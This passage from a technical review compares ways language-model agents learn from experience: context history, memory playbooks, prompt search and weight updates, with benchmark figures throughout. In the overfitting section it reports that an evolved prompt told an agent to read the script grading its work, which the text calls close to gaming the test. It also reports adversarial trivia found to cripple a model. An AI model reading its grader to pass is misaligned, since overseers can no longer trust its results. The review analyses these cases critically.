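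Reinforcement learning reduced these faults without removing them. After 30,000 updates on its own reasoning and actions, the smallest model increased the share of buttons it tried by about 12 percentage points. The share of presses that went to the most frequent button fell from 70% to 35% in contexts with up to ten repetitions of one button, but it stayed high when there were many repetitions. Adding a reward of 1 for each untried button during training raised the share of buttons tried further, from 50% to 70%. Training also helped in noughts and crosses, which requires a sequence of moves. Against a random opponent, the model's average result rose from 0.15 to 0.75, where 1 is a win and −1 a loss.

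A much simpler remedy worked best. When the program made the agent try every button once at the start, the largest model, with its weights frozen, nearly matched UCB. It could use the evidence well enough once it had some. On a real task, though, nobody can list all the options in advance, so a developer can apply this rule only in part, for example by requiring the database agent to look at every table before answering.

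### Continual Learning Bench

Buttons and category labels are a long way from office work. Asawa and colleagues built Continual Learning Bench to test learning on six longer tasks, one of which is the database of product reviews. Each task is a sequence of related problems with a hidden structure that a model could not know from its training:

| Task | Problems | What the agent can learn | Reward |
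|---|---|---|---|
| Database questions | 40 | Tables, column meanings and units | Queries saved, if the answer is correct |
| Bug fixes in two Python projects | 19 | Where the relevant code and tests are | Steps saved, if the fix works |
| Radio-spectrum monitoring | 90 | Which transmitters exist, including silent ones | Overlap with the true occupied spectrum |
| Patient-survival estimates | 20 | Factors that affect survival across five studies | Improvement on a study-wide average |
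| Poker | 120 | The fixed habits of scripted opponents | Profit |
| Furniture-sales forecasts | 12 | Growth and price patterns across shops | Accuracy |

To compare tasks with different rewards, the benchmark expresses an agent's gain as a share of the improvement that was still possible:

normalised gain = (reward with experience − reward without) / (maximum reward − reward without)

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, scored an average of 0.551 on database questions when it kept its experience from earlier questions and 0.205 when it started each question afresh. Its normalised gain was (0.551 − 0.205) / (1 − 0.205), or about 44%.

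Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in the context had the highest average gain over the six tasks, at 25.4%. The table shows the three models that Asawa and colleagues tested with more than one method. Mem0 extracts short memories and retrieves the most relevant ones, and ACE keeps a playbook of lessons. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex summarise the conversation when it grows too long.

| Model | Method | Normalised gain | Cost of one full run |
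|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Full history | 25.4% | $30.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code | 23.9% | $38.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad | 18.2% | $31.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0 | 20.2% | $18.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | Full history | 20.1% | $18.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 14.6% | $27.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE | 8.6% | $62.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | Notepad | 7.8% | $14.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Notepad | 9.4% | $13.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Full history | 6.2% | $15.2 |

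ACE's 8.6% should be compared with the 20.1% for full history with the same model, not with Sonnet's 25.4%. Full history was not always best, since Mem0 matched it with GPT-5.4 and the notepad beat it with Gemini.

The averages also hide large differences between tasks. With full history, Sonnet's results work out to a gain of 71% on sales forecasts, 23–25% each on the database, bug fixes and radio spectrum, 7% on patient survival and 3% on poker, so sales forecasts supply nearly half of the total. With the notepad, Sonnet did slightly better on sales forecasts (75%) and much worse on poker (−25%). The difference on poker accounts for about 4.5 of the 7.2 points between the two methods' averages.

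Poker is an unreliable basis for ranking the methods. Asawa and colleagues ran each system five times with experience but only once without it, so luck in that single run affects every gain. With GPT-5.4, poker profits without experience ranged from 81 to 142 big blinds across four of the methods, a spread larger than any of those methods' gains. Asawa and colleagues' public leaderboard also gives somewhat different averages. It puts Claude Code level with full history at 24.1% and the GPT-5.4 notepad at 15.6% instead of 7.8%. The benchmark is good evidence that models learn from experience in context and that a plain history is hard to beat, but it is weak evidence for the exact order of the methods.

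### When the environment changes

Besides adding the new price column, the database migration after question 20 splits a date column in two, deletes 30% of the original dates, moves product attributes to a new table, and adds a verification column that is only 70% complete. Like the old price column, the old date column can still be queried without an error, so the agent gets no warning.

*Recurrent Harness for Agentic Continual Learning* (Xiao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent using Claude Opus 4.8 that relied on its own outdated note. The agent had written that the correct prices came from the column `prc`. At question 23, after a migration, the harness retrieved this note, and the agent checked only `prc`, although the right value was in the new column `prc_v2`.

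Agents can also revise their conclusions on too little evidence. In a sales-forecasting run that Asawa and colleagues describe, the agent scored 0.945, concluded that it had overestimated demand for one bed frame in New York, and forecast flat sales of about 228 a year. After its next score, 0.936, it concluded that it had underestimated demand, and it forecast that sales would grow about 16% a year, from 321 to 580. Each score covered 75 forecasts at once, so neither was much evidence about a single bed frame.

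In the patient-survival task, the fifteenth dataset lacked the variables that defined 28 of the 36 patient groups. The agent had seen these variables in earlier studies, but instead of using that information, it concluded that the groups belonged to some other study. It gave all 28 the same average and scored 0.005, close to zero.

Asawa and colleagues try to measure this weakness by separating the gain on the first problem after each change, which they call stability, from the gain on the problems that follow, which they call plasticity. Xiao and colleagues found that, with full history, stability contributed between −0.5 and 2.4 points to the gains of three newer models, while plasticity contributed 19.6 to 29.0. The individual failures are more convincing evidence of the weakness than these totals, because few problems count towards stability. In the database task, only two of the 40 questions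 do, and one of those is the first question, when the agent has no experience to use.

An agent can get better at revising its beliefs without any training. Xiao and colleagues built a harness, ReHarness, that has the model reread the notes it used on each problem and rewrite them in light of the result. The model can add to a note only what comes from the attempt that originally produced that note. In the database example, the revised note included an instruction to list every column that looked like a price, and the agent answered question 25 correctly with two queries. With Opus 4.8, revision raised the average gain from 14.4% to 21.7%, compared with 19.1% for full history. Revision helped little in poker, where good decisions often lose money, so the result is weak evidence of whether a note was right.

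### Newer models

The public leaderboard still lists only the original twelve systems, but researchers have run the benchmark on several newer models. Xiao and colleagues report full-history gains of 19.1% for Claude Opus 4.8, 29.9% for GPT-5.5 and 23.4% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (Huang and Ma, 2026) reports 18.3% for GPT-5.4, 17.6% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 16.0% for Gemini 3 Flash and 14.7% for MiniMax-M3. GPT-5.5 gained clearly more than GPT-5.4, while Opus 4.8 gained about the same as the 19.5% that Asawa and colleagues measured for Opus 4.7. The teams used different settings, so small differences mean little. More capable models do not seem to show reliably larger gains.

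*Continual Learning Exam* tests still newer models on 120 professional jobs, with their weights frozen. Each job has five levels that build on earlier work, and an agent must pass each level to reach the next. The best system, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 47.7% of all levels and finished 23.3% of the jobs, so it averaged about 1.6 levels in the jobs it did not finish. Across 17 systems, giving the agent feedback after a failure and one chance to revise raised the share of levels passed by a median of 5.3 percentage points.

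These scores are weaker evidence of learning than the gains are, because the exam does not compare each agent with a copy that has no memory. An agent may fail level three because it forgot something from level one, or because level three is hard. The 5.3 points include both the effect of the feedback and the effect of getting a second try.

### Which attempts to keep in view

When the full history costs too much to keep, the harness has to select which past attempts to show the model. Xiao and colleagues compared keeping the full history with retrieving the five attempts whose questions were most similar to the current one. With Opus 4.8 on Continual Learning Bench, five attempts gave a gain of 16.5% for about $85, while the full history gave 19.1% for about $314. Retrieving 20 attempts gave a gain close to that of the full history. Across three benchmarks and three models, five similar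 attempts did as well as the full history, with an average gain of 16.8% compared with 16.4% for the full history.

Similarity is only one possible criterion for selecting past attempts. The bandit experiments support selecting successful attempts and including some random variation. For the database agent, recency should count too, because queries that succeeded before the migration may be out of date. A harness that selects only successes would also leave out the failed query that first revealed the change.

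Choosing is harder when the harness stores conclusions instead of whole attempts. Huang and Ma split the stored knowledge of four systems into single claims and reran later problems with one claim removed at a time. Between 12% and 33% of the claims made performance worse. Their test would flag about 2.5% of harmless claims by chance, so most of the claims it flagged were probably harmful. Mem0 had the lowest rates, at 12–13%, and ACE had 19–23%.

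Their remedy is to delay generalisations. The harness immediately stores what the agent has observed directly, such as that a table lists prices in cents. If the agent infers a wider rule from one problem, the harness withholds it until supporting observations outnumber contrary ones by at least three, and withdraws it if later evidence reverses the balance. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, this raised the average database reward to 0.281, from 0.225 when the harness accepted every claim at once. Giving the agent the full history instead scored 0.256, which was better than accepting every claim but worse than filtering them.

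## Can written lessons and prompt search replace weight updates?

Text can replace a weight update when the agent lacks a fact or procedure that someone could write down, and learning this way usually takes far fewer attempts. Text helps much less when the model can't yet do the work at all. The methods below keep the language model frozen, although one trains a small network beside it. After an attempt, they store different things, such as advice, past cases or numerical returns.

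### From reflections to playbooks

An early method, *Reflexion* (2023), has the model turn feedback, sometimes just "success" or "failure", into a short written summary. The harness puts that summary in the context for the next attempt. If the database agent reported a price 100 times too high, the summary might read, "Electronics prices are in cents. Divide by 100 next time." On AlfWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, agents using Reflexion beat strong baselines by 22 percentage points within 12 rounds of learning.

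Part of the benefit of reflecting may come from trying again. In *Illusions of reflection* (2025), eight models improved after reflecting on their answers, but a plain instruction to retry worked about as well as two of the reflection formats. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), however, every model got worse on its second pass at a subjective film-rating task, by 5.1% to 29.2%, while human annotators improved by 17.8%.

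Reflections also pile up, and condensing them can reduce accuracy. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that rewrote all its notes after each task. On AppWorld, where an agent completes tasks through simulated everyday apps, the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model cut the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% of an agent with no notes. Zhang and colleagues call this context collapse.

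Their own method, ACE, avoids full rewrites by keeping a playbook of separate entries. Each entry has an identifier and two counters, for how often it helped and how often it misled the agent. For the database, one might be:

> db-07 (helpful 6, harmful 0): Electronics prices are in cents. Divide by 100 before comparing categories.

The same model plays three roles:

1. The Generator attempts a task with the playbook in its context and marks the entries that helped or misled it.
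2. The Reflector reads the attempt and its outcome, and extracts lessons.
3. The Curator turns these lessons into new entries or small changes to existing ones. Ordinary code then merges them into the playbook and removes near-duplicates.

With DeepSeek-V3.1 as the model, ACE raised the average AppWorld score from 42.4% to 59.4%, while filling the context with worked examples raised it only to 46.0%. ACE still reached 55.1% without the Reflector or repeated passes through the training tasks, so most of the gain came from keeping an itemised playbook. But on Continual Learning Bench, ACE did much worse than keeping the full history.

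ACE's results depended heavily on the quality of its feedback. It still reached 57.2% on AppWorld without seeing correct answers, because running code shows whether it works. Labelling terms in financial documents offers no such signal, and when ACE learned during that test without the correct answers, its accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.3%. With the answers, it rose to 76.7%. Without reliable feedback, an agent that writes its own lessons can get worse, much like one that trains on bad rewards.

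The later system in *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) automates more of the process by revising its procedure for building the context as well as the context itself. It reached higher training accuracy than ACE with 4.8 times fewer attempts. Its contexts ranged from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens, depending on the task.

### Retrieving past cases with a trained selector

A written lesson leaves out most of the attempt it came from. *Memento*, also known as AgentFly (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025), stores past cases instead and trains a small network to choose among them. Each case records the task, the plan the agent followed and whether it succeeded. A case from the database might be ("cheapest pair of headphones", "find the lowest `prc` and divide by 100", 1), where 1 means the plan succeeded.

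The agent's policy then has two parts:

π(a | s, M) = Σ_c μ(c | s, M) · p_LLM(a | s, c)

Here s is the current situation, M is the bank of cases, μ is the probability of retrieving case c, and p_LLM is the frozen language model's probability of taking action a given that case.

The simple version of Memento retrieves the cases whose tasks most resemble the current one. This can mislead the agent. For a question about the average price of headphones, the closest match may be a question about the average price of staplers, which are in dollars. The trained version instead estimates Q(s, c), the probability that the agent will succeed at task s with case c in view, and retrieves the cases with the highest estimates. Its loss is:

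L = −r · log Q(s, c) − (1 − r) · log(1 − Q(s, c))

The reward r is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the network gives the stapler case a value of 0.7 and the agent then fails, the loss is 1.20. Training lowers that value, so the agent becomes less likely to retrieve the stapler case for similar questions.

Zhou and colleagues derive Memento's method from Q-learning, but Memento uses cases only for planning and treats each retrieval as a single step. No value is therefore passed back from later steps, and the loss becomes that of an ordinary classifier. The classifier is a two-layer network, tiny compared with the language models it is used with.

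Memento scored 66.6% on a set of web-research questions, compared with 51.8% for the best trained system. This is weak evidence about memory versus training, because Memento used GPT-4.1 and o4-mini while the trained system used a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. Comparing Memento with and without its case memory is a fairer test, and the memory improved results on unfamiliar kinds of task by 4.7 to 9.6 points.

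### Lessons from comparing attempts

*Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025), from a team at Tencent, keeps GRPO's comparison between attempts but replaces the numerical advantage with a written explanation:

1. The model attempts each question several times, five in the main experiments, with its current list of lessons in the context.
2. A program scores the attempts and skips any group in which all the scores are equal.
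3. The model summarises each attempt, explains why some did better than others, and writes a short lesson.
4. After a batch of questions, the model decides whether to add lessons to the list, delete or modify old ones, or leave the list alone.

Suppose two of five database attempts correctly count only the verified purchases, and the other three count every row. The stored lesson might be "Filter on `vrf` before counting, because the table also contains unverified purchases."

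The team ran three rounds of this on 100 mathematics problems for about $18. DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, which could also run code, improved from 80.0% to 82.7% on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, and from 67.9% to 73.3% on the 2025 problems. With one attempt per practice problem instead of five, it reached only 80.4% and 69.3%, so comparing attempts seems to improve the lessons. When the model wrote the same number of lessons without any practice, its scores fell slightly.

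The method did not help every model. QwQ-32B, a smaller model, fell from 27.5% to 25.5% in first-attempt accuracy on a subset of web-search questions. These percentages would fit a subset of 51 questions and, if so, the model got one fewer right.

### Adjusting a frozen model's scores

The methods so far depend on the model following what it reads. *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduces JitRL, which directly changes the probabilities of the model's actions by adjusting its logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities.

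After each attempt, a language model rates every step, and a program adds up the discounted ratings from that step onwards to get its return, G. JitRL stores the situation, the action and the return. A database record might be ("needs an electronics price", "query `prc_v2`", 0.9). When the agent meets a similar situation, the program retrieves the nearest records and calculates:

V̂(s) = average return of all the retrieved records

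Q̂(s, a) = average return of the retrieved records that used action a

Â(s, a) = Q̂(s, a) − V̂(s)

z′(s, a) = z(s, a) + β · Â(s, a)

Here z is the original logit, z′ is the adjusted one, and β sets the strength of the adjustment. Suppose the program finds three records. Two queried the old price column and each had a return of 0, and one queried the new column and had a return of 0.9. V̂ is 0.3, so the advantages are −0.3 for the old column and 0.6 for the new one. If the frozen model gives the old column a probability of 80% and the new one 20%, a β of 2 raises the new column's probability to 60%.

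Li and colleagues prove that this adjustment gives the best trade-off between expected advantage and KL divergence from the original model. The adjusted policy has the same form as the KL-penalised policies used in offline learning, with the frozen model in place of the logged policy. JitRL trains no network and computes its values as simple averages over stored attempts.

Those averages don't cover an action that no record contains. With a fixed probability, JitRL values such an action at V̂ plus a bonus that shrinks as more records are retrieved. Otherwise it assigns a value of zero, which discourages the action whenever past returns were positive. The agent also chooses from a short list of candidate actions, so changing their scores can't help if the right action isn't on the list.

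On WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, Li and colleagues let each agent attempt every task five times in a row. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average success rate was 35.6% without learning, 41.1% with Reflexion, 41.4% with transcripts of past attempts in the context, and about 47% with JitRL. Reflexion's written reflections were no better than raw transcripts here. JitRL also beat a trained agent, WebRL, at less than a thirtieth of the cost, but WebRL used a different model, Llama 3.1 70B.

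### How GEPA searches for a prompt

GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto) treats learning as a search for better instructions. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, designed it for systems that may call a model several times with a different prompt for each call. One prompt might write a search query, for example, and another might summarise the results. GEPA divides its training examples into a feedback set and a validation set, and then repeats these steps:

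1. It picks a set of prompts from its pool of candidates and runs the system on three examples from the feedback set.
2. It collects the model's reasoning, any tool results, the scores and any written feedback, such as an error message.
3. A language model reads this record along with one of the current prompts, diagnoses what went wrong, and writes a revised prompt.
4. The system runs the same three examples with the revised prompt. If the average score improves, GEPA tests the new candidate on the whole validation set and adds it to the pool.

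When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average validation score. A variant also merges prompts from different branches of the search.

The choice in step 1 matters because always revising the best candidate can leave the search stuck. GEPA keeps the candidates that do best on at least one validation example, and drops any that another candidate matches or beats everywhere. Suppose three prompts have these scores on three database questions:

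| Prompt | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 |

GEPA drops C because A does at least as well on every question and better on one. It keeps B, despite its low average, because only B solves question 3. A and B form the Pareto set. A leads on two questions and B on one, so GEPA picks A to revise two-thirds of the time and B one-third. In tests on four tasks with Qwen3-8B, this rule gave an average gain of 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always revising the best candidate.

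Prompt search can add a general procedure to a prompt. In a system for answering questions from Wikipedia, the original prompt was little more than a list of the fields to read and the field to produce. GEPA added an explanation that the first search usually finds only some of the necessary documents, and an instruction to use the second query to look for the missing ones instead of rephrasing the question. The evolved prompt also includes a more specific detail, an example about the population of Madeira.

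### Does GEPA beat GRPO?

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO on six tasks, both with Qwen3-8B:

| Task | Original | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| HoVer (finding evidence for claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| PUPA (answering without leaking private details) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
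| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

GEPA beat GRPO by an average of 6 points across six tasks and used up to 35 times fewer rollouts. HotpotQA and HoVer accounted for over 90% of that lead. On the other four tasks, GEPA led by an average of only 0.7 points, and GRPO did better on one of them, AIME.

GEPA's large leads were both on document-search tasks, which suited it unusually well. The original prompts explained almost nothing about the search, so better instructions could add a lot. GEPA's feedback also listed the correct documents the system had not yet found, while GRPO received only a score. Part of the lead may therefore come from better feedback and not from the choice of prompts over weights. SDPO shows that a weight update can also use written feedback, but Agrawal and colleagues did not test such a method.

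The 35-fold figure comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts and GRPO had a budget of 24,000. GEPA's full budgets ranged from 1,839 to 7,051 rollouts, so comparing total budgets gives a ratio between 3 and 13. Most of GEPA's rollouts only checked candidates on the validation set. Revising the prompts took at most 90 additional language-model calls on any task with Qwen3-8B, too few to change these ratios much.

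The GRPO runs were fairly small. Each trained a rank-16 LoRA adapter for 500 steps, with 12 rollouts for each of four questions per step, or 24,000 rollouts in total. Agrawal and colleagues cite other GRPO projects that used hundreds of thousands. They also report accumulating gradients for 20 steps before each update. If these were full training steps, each run changed the weights only 25 times. GRPO gained one point on HotpotQA and lost one on IFBench, which suggests that it had barely begun to learn those tasks.

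The adapter is a less likely cause, given Thinking Machines' results with even smaller ones. When Agrawal and colleagues trained all the weights on a simpler version of HoVer, GEPA's lead was similar. They also tried several values for the learning rate and other settings. The results are good evidence that GEPA learns more than GRPO from a few thousand attempts, but they don't show how well GRPO would do with a longer run.

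GEPA does not seem to have had an unfair advantage from a stronger model writing prompts that passed on knowledge the smaller model lacked. *When Does GEPA Merge Help?* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original experiments used the same model to do the task and revise the prompts. Other work with GEPA does use a stronger model to write the prompts. In *AdaGEPA* (Chen, Wang and Chen, 2026), GPT-5.1 wrote prompts for GPT-4.1 mini, so gains in that setup may partly reflect what GPT-5.1 already knew.

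Zhao and colleagues also repeated GEPA runs with different random seeds. With Qwen3-8B, the standard deviation was 4.0 points on HotpotQA, 3.0 on HoVer and 2.2 on IFBench. GEPA's leads on the two search tasks are much larger than these deviations, but its 2.7-point lead on IFBench could easily be due to chance. All six tasks stayed the same throughout, so GEPA never had to correct outdated instructions.

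### When a prompt memorises its tasks

A developer who keeps adding new work to an agent needs a prompt that keeps working as tasks are added. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi, 2026) tested this on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a collection of command-line tasks, with GPT-5.5 as the agent's model. GEPA had 200 attempts to improve the agent on 12 hard tasks. Wang and colleagues then tested the agent on those tasks plus ten new ones, and gave GEPA another 200 attempts to improve it on all 22.

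They did the same with two methods that can change the harness. Meta Harness edits the harness's code. RELAI-VCL can edit prompts, tools and code, and rejects any change that breaks a task the agent could already do.

| Method | First 12 tasks | All 22, before further optimisation | All 22, after further optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 56.8% | 56.8% |
| GEPA | 70.8% | 54.5% | 72.7% |
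| Meta Harness | 66.6% | 68.2% | 59.1% |
| RELAI-VCL | 79.2% | 72.7% | 77.3% |

GEPA improved the agent on the tasks it had practised but made it slightly worse on the larger set. The published rates imply that the revised agent succeeded in 7 of 20 attempts at the new tasks and the original in 10 of 20. With only two attempts per task, that difference could be chance. Wang and colleagues work for RELAI, whose method performed best.

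The prompts are stronger evidence of overfitting. GEPA's prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 after the first round and 195 after the second. The 103-line version had a general checklist and three lessons headed with the names of individual tasks. One, for setting up a web server, gave the exact location for `hello.html`. It also included an instruction to read the script that would check the agent's work, which is close to gaming the test. The second round added two more task-specific lessons. None of these task-specific lessons would help an agent assemble a protein sequence, which was one of the new tasks.

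GEPA's standard instructions encourage this by requiring the model that revises prompts to include all the "niche and domain specific factual information" in the examples. Such information is useful on HotpotQA because every question uses the same search system. The Terminal-Bench tasks have little in common, so details from one are mostly irrelevant to another. A prompt in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) has similar traces of its training examples, including a warning about long paragraphs that describe railroads.

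Irrelevant text in a prompt can sharply reduce a model's accuracy. Agrawal and colleagues ran GEPA in reverse, searching for irrelevant additions that would make GPT-5 Mini fail. A few sentences of trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins cut its AIME accuracy from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model began copying a placeholder instead of giving an answer. The trivia was selected for its harmful effect, so ordinary irrelevant text should do far less damage. Still, developers should test an evolved prompt on tasks that weren't used to write it, including some of a different kind.

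In the first round, Meta Harness made more general code changes, such as better detection of when a command had finished. The published rates imply 14 successes in 20 attempts at the new tasks. The second round made the agent worse, so editing code instead of prompts does not guarantee lasting progress either.

### What text can carry

Written lessons work best for information that the model lacks but could use immediately, such as the units of a column, the purpose of a second search, or the correct way to call an app. These lessons can also transfer between models. Prompts that GEPA evolved with Qwen3-8B raised GPT-4.1 mini's average score by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 points for prompts evolved with GPT-4.1 mini itself. A LoRA adapter trained for one of these models would not fit the other.

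Text looks much weaker as a way to improve a model's reasoning. The Tencent team presents its method as a cheap alternative to reinforcement learning, because DeepSeek with written lessons outscored trained models with 32 billion parameters. But DeepSeek outscored them before it had any lessons. The same paper's results for smaller models allow a closer comparison:

| Model | Method | Approximate cost | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
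|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Written lessons | $4 | 29.1 → 33.5 | 19.5 → 25.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Reinforcement learning (ReTool) | $10,000 | 29.6 → 67.0 | 23.1 → 49.3 |

Training added 37 points on the 2024 problems, and written lessons added four. The base models differ, and ReTool used far more data, so some of the gap might close with more practice, but it is too large for those differences alone to explain. GRPO's lead over GEPA on AIME also suggests that training has an advantage, although the lead is only about two of the 30 problems.

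One likely reason is that a list of advice can't cover the thousands of small choices involved in solving a hard mathematics problem, such as when to check a step or abandon an approach. A model may also fail to act on advice it understands, as the largest model often did in the button experiments of Schmied and colleagues. JitRL can avoid this problem by changing the action's score directly, but only if the right action is already among the candidates.

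How much an agent can improve through text therefore depends on its model. Agrawal and colleagues attribute part of GEPA's success to recent improvements in how well models follow instructions and reflect on their mistakes. If an agent already writes good SQL, nearly everything it needs to learn about the product database would fit on a page or two. If its SQL is poor, training is the better choice, and a developer can still add the evolved prompt afterwards.

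## Which gains more from the same experience, context or weights?

Studies that compare learning in context with updating weights often give them different feedback or different numbers of attempts, as the tests of GEPA against GRPO did. Three papers from 2026 compare them more fairly, but their results differ. Mirtaheri and colleagues found that keeping past attempts in context helped an agent far more than updating its weights. Fallah and colleagues found that weight updates helped a great deal and context did not help at all. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) found that the better method depended on how the tasks changed.

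### Scoring each task before learning from it

Mirtaheri and colleagues gave the open-weight model Qwen3.5-9B 109 tasks in four environments:

- 22 bug reports for xarray, a Python library, from a benchmark of real software bugs called SWE-bench Verified
- 21 file-handling tasks in AppWorld's simulated apps
- 22 measurement tasks in ScienceWorld, a laboratory that the agent controls through text commands
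- 44 faulty SQL queries to repair, all for one financial database, from the benchmark BIRD-Critic

Within an environment, the agent meets the tasks one at a time in a random order. It goes through the same steps with each:

1. The agent makes 16 attempts with the same context and weights. The share that succeed is its score for the task.
2. The attempts and their feedback then enter the context, change the weights, or both.
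3. The agent makes another 16 attempts at the same task and learns from those too, but they do not affect the score.

If four of the first 16 attempts succeed, the task scores 25%, even if all 16 succeed in the second round. So if an agent outscores one without adaptation, the gain must come from what it learned on earlier tasks. The team repeated the procedure with five task orders.

For in-context learning, the harness replayed whole past attempts, including tool results and final feedback, in up to 75,776 tokens of context. It kept either the first successful attempt at each task or the best attempt from every round, even if that attempt had failed. When the context was full, it either dropped the oldest attempts or stopped adding new ones. Of these four combinations, keeping first successes and adding nothing once the context was full worked best on average. For weight updates, GRPO or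 SDPO trained a LoRA adapter that carried over from task to task.

| Method | xarray | AppWorld | ScienceWorld | Database | Mean success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 13.4% | 57.7% | 15.6% | 28.5% | 28.8% |
| SDPO | 16.8% | 44.8% | 19.2% | 27.8% | 27.1% |
| GRPO | 21.8% | 61.3% | 31.8% | 33.1% | 37.0% |
| Best context policy | 33.4% | 78.2% | 53.2% | 32.7% | 49.4% |
| Same policy plus SDPO | 35.2% | 76.8% | 50.2% | 30.6% | 48.2% |
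| Same policy plus GRPO | 37.6% | 74.5% | 58.1% | 36.3% | 51.6% |

Context added 20.6 points and GRPO added 8.2. Even the weakest of the four context policies averaged 43.5%, well above GRPO alone, so context's advantage does not depend on picking the best policy afterwards.

The AppWorld result probably overstates the benefit of context. Its 21 tasks come from seven templates with three variants each, so a stored success can be close to a worked answer for a later task. The xarray bugs have no such templates, but context still raised success on them by 20 points. Context also helped with very little experience. Under the policy that kept the best attempt from every round until the context was full, only about three earlier xarray tasks fit, yet the agent solved 35.6%.

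GRPO had little training. It used 32 attempts and eight updates per task, or 704 attempts over 22 tasks, while the GRPO runs that Agrawal and colleagues compared with GEPA used 24,000 attempts. SDPO got 48 attempts per task but only three updates, because the team's implementation allowed one update per round. The table therefore compares complete procedures, and SDPO may have done poorly partly because it had so few updates.

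### Fewer lookups and fewer checks

The agent with past attempts in context wasted less effort. On AppWorld, it soon stopped consulting the apps' documentation almost entirely. It also searched less code on xarray and looked around the laboratory less often in ScienceWorld. In all four environments, its successful attempts were shorter than the unadapted agent's, so it was not simply giving up sooner.

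The same tendency to take fewer steps caused trouble on the database. As the sequence went on, the in-context agent increasingly submitted a repaired query without running any query first. On the last task of one sequence, it did this in all 16 attempts, while the GRPO-trained agent queried the database before answering in all 16 of its attempts. Every attempt by both agents failed anyway, because the grader expected the rows in an order the task had not specified.

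The database is also the only environment where context did not beat GRPO. Context scored 32.7% and GRPO 33.1%, with standard errors of 1.5 and 1.1 points, so they effectively tied. The two policies that also kept failed attempts scored 28.5% and 27.9%, no better than no adaptation. Skipped checks are a plausible reason context did not win here, since an agent that knows the tables still has to check whether a particular repair returns the right rows. But the database sequence was also twice as long as the others, which gave GRPO more training, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

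Mirtaheri and colleagues found that adding GRPO to in-context learning restored many of the checks. They tested this with the policy that kept the best attempt from every round until there was no room for more. Lookups stayed low on xarray, AppWorld and ScienceWorld, but the agent more often reran the same test after editing code, read data back after changing it, and inspected a substance while heating it. On the database, querying fell at first, then recovered towards its original level.

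GRPO can do this because all 16 attempts in a round share one context. Suppose four attempts query the database first and three of them succeed, while three of the other 12 succeed. The mean reward is 0.375. This version of GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, so an attempt's advantage is its reward minus the mean. The advantage averages 0.375 for the attempts that queried first and −0.125 for the rest, so the update makes querying first more probable. With frozen weights, no comparable mechanism corrects a shortcut that the retained attempts encourage.

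SDPO did not restore the checks as consistently. Its teacher's context often includes a successful attempt at the same task. Mirtaheri and colleagues hypothesize that the teacher therefore has less need to look anything up, and that the student may learn to skip the same steps. This fits the database results without context, where SDPO reduced querying and shortened attempts but did not raise success.

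It is less clear that the restored checks caused the higher scores. On one AppWorld task, the agent had to split an electricity bill between housemates. It succeeded in 10 of 16 attempts with context alone and in all 16 with GRPO added, but it read the payment requests back before finishing in only seven of those 16. On one database task, all 16 attempts with GRPO ran a query but only two succeeded, while none of the 16 with SDPO ran one, yet six succeeded. The team did not test what happens when a harness forces or forbids the checks.

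How much GRPO helps also depends on the context policy. With the policy used in this analysis, GRPO raised mean success from 43.5% to 49.8%, with gains in all 20 combinations of environment and task order. With the best policy, it raised mean success by 2.2 points. Success rose in four of the five task orders, but more than half of the total gain came from one order, where the mean rose from 47.5% to 54.2%. In two larger environments, with 32 and 64 tasks, adding GRPO to context raised success by 6.4 and 4.3 points, though the team ran only one task order in each.

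The team reran the finished agents on tasks they had already seen, removing either the adapter or the retained attempts. In all eight comparisons, the agents did better with both parts than with either one alone. One agent solved 43.8% of the xarray tasks with both, 32.1% with only its adapter and 23.6% with only its retained attempts. The adapter had apparently stored something that the context did not contain, although some of it may have been memorised answers.

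### New domains, changed facts and noisy data

Harrington and colleagues tested eight methods on Qwen3-8B as its tasks changed in stages. GEPA carried a prompt from stage to stage, ACE carried a playbook, and four methods carried updated weights: supervised fine-tuning, GRPO, SDPO and SDFT (self-distillation from demonstrations). The other two compressed context into a small set of added or temporary weights and learned little. Each stage had about 500 training examples, so the four weight-update methods made only about 16 updates per stage.

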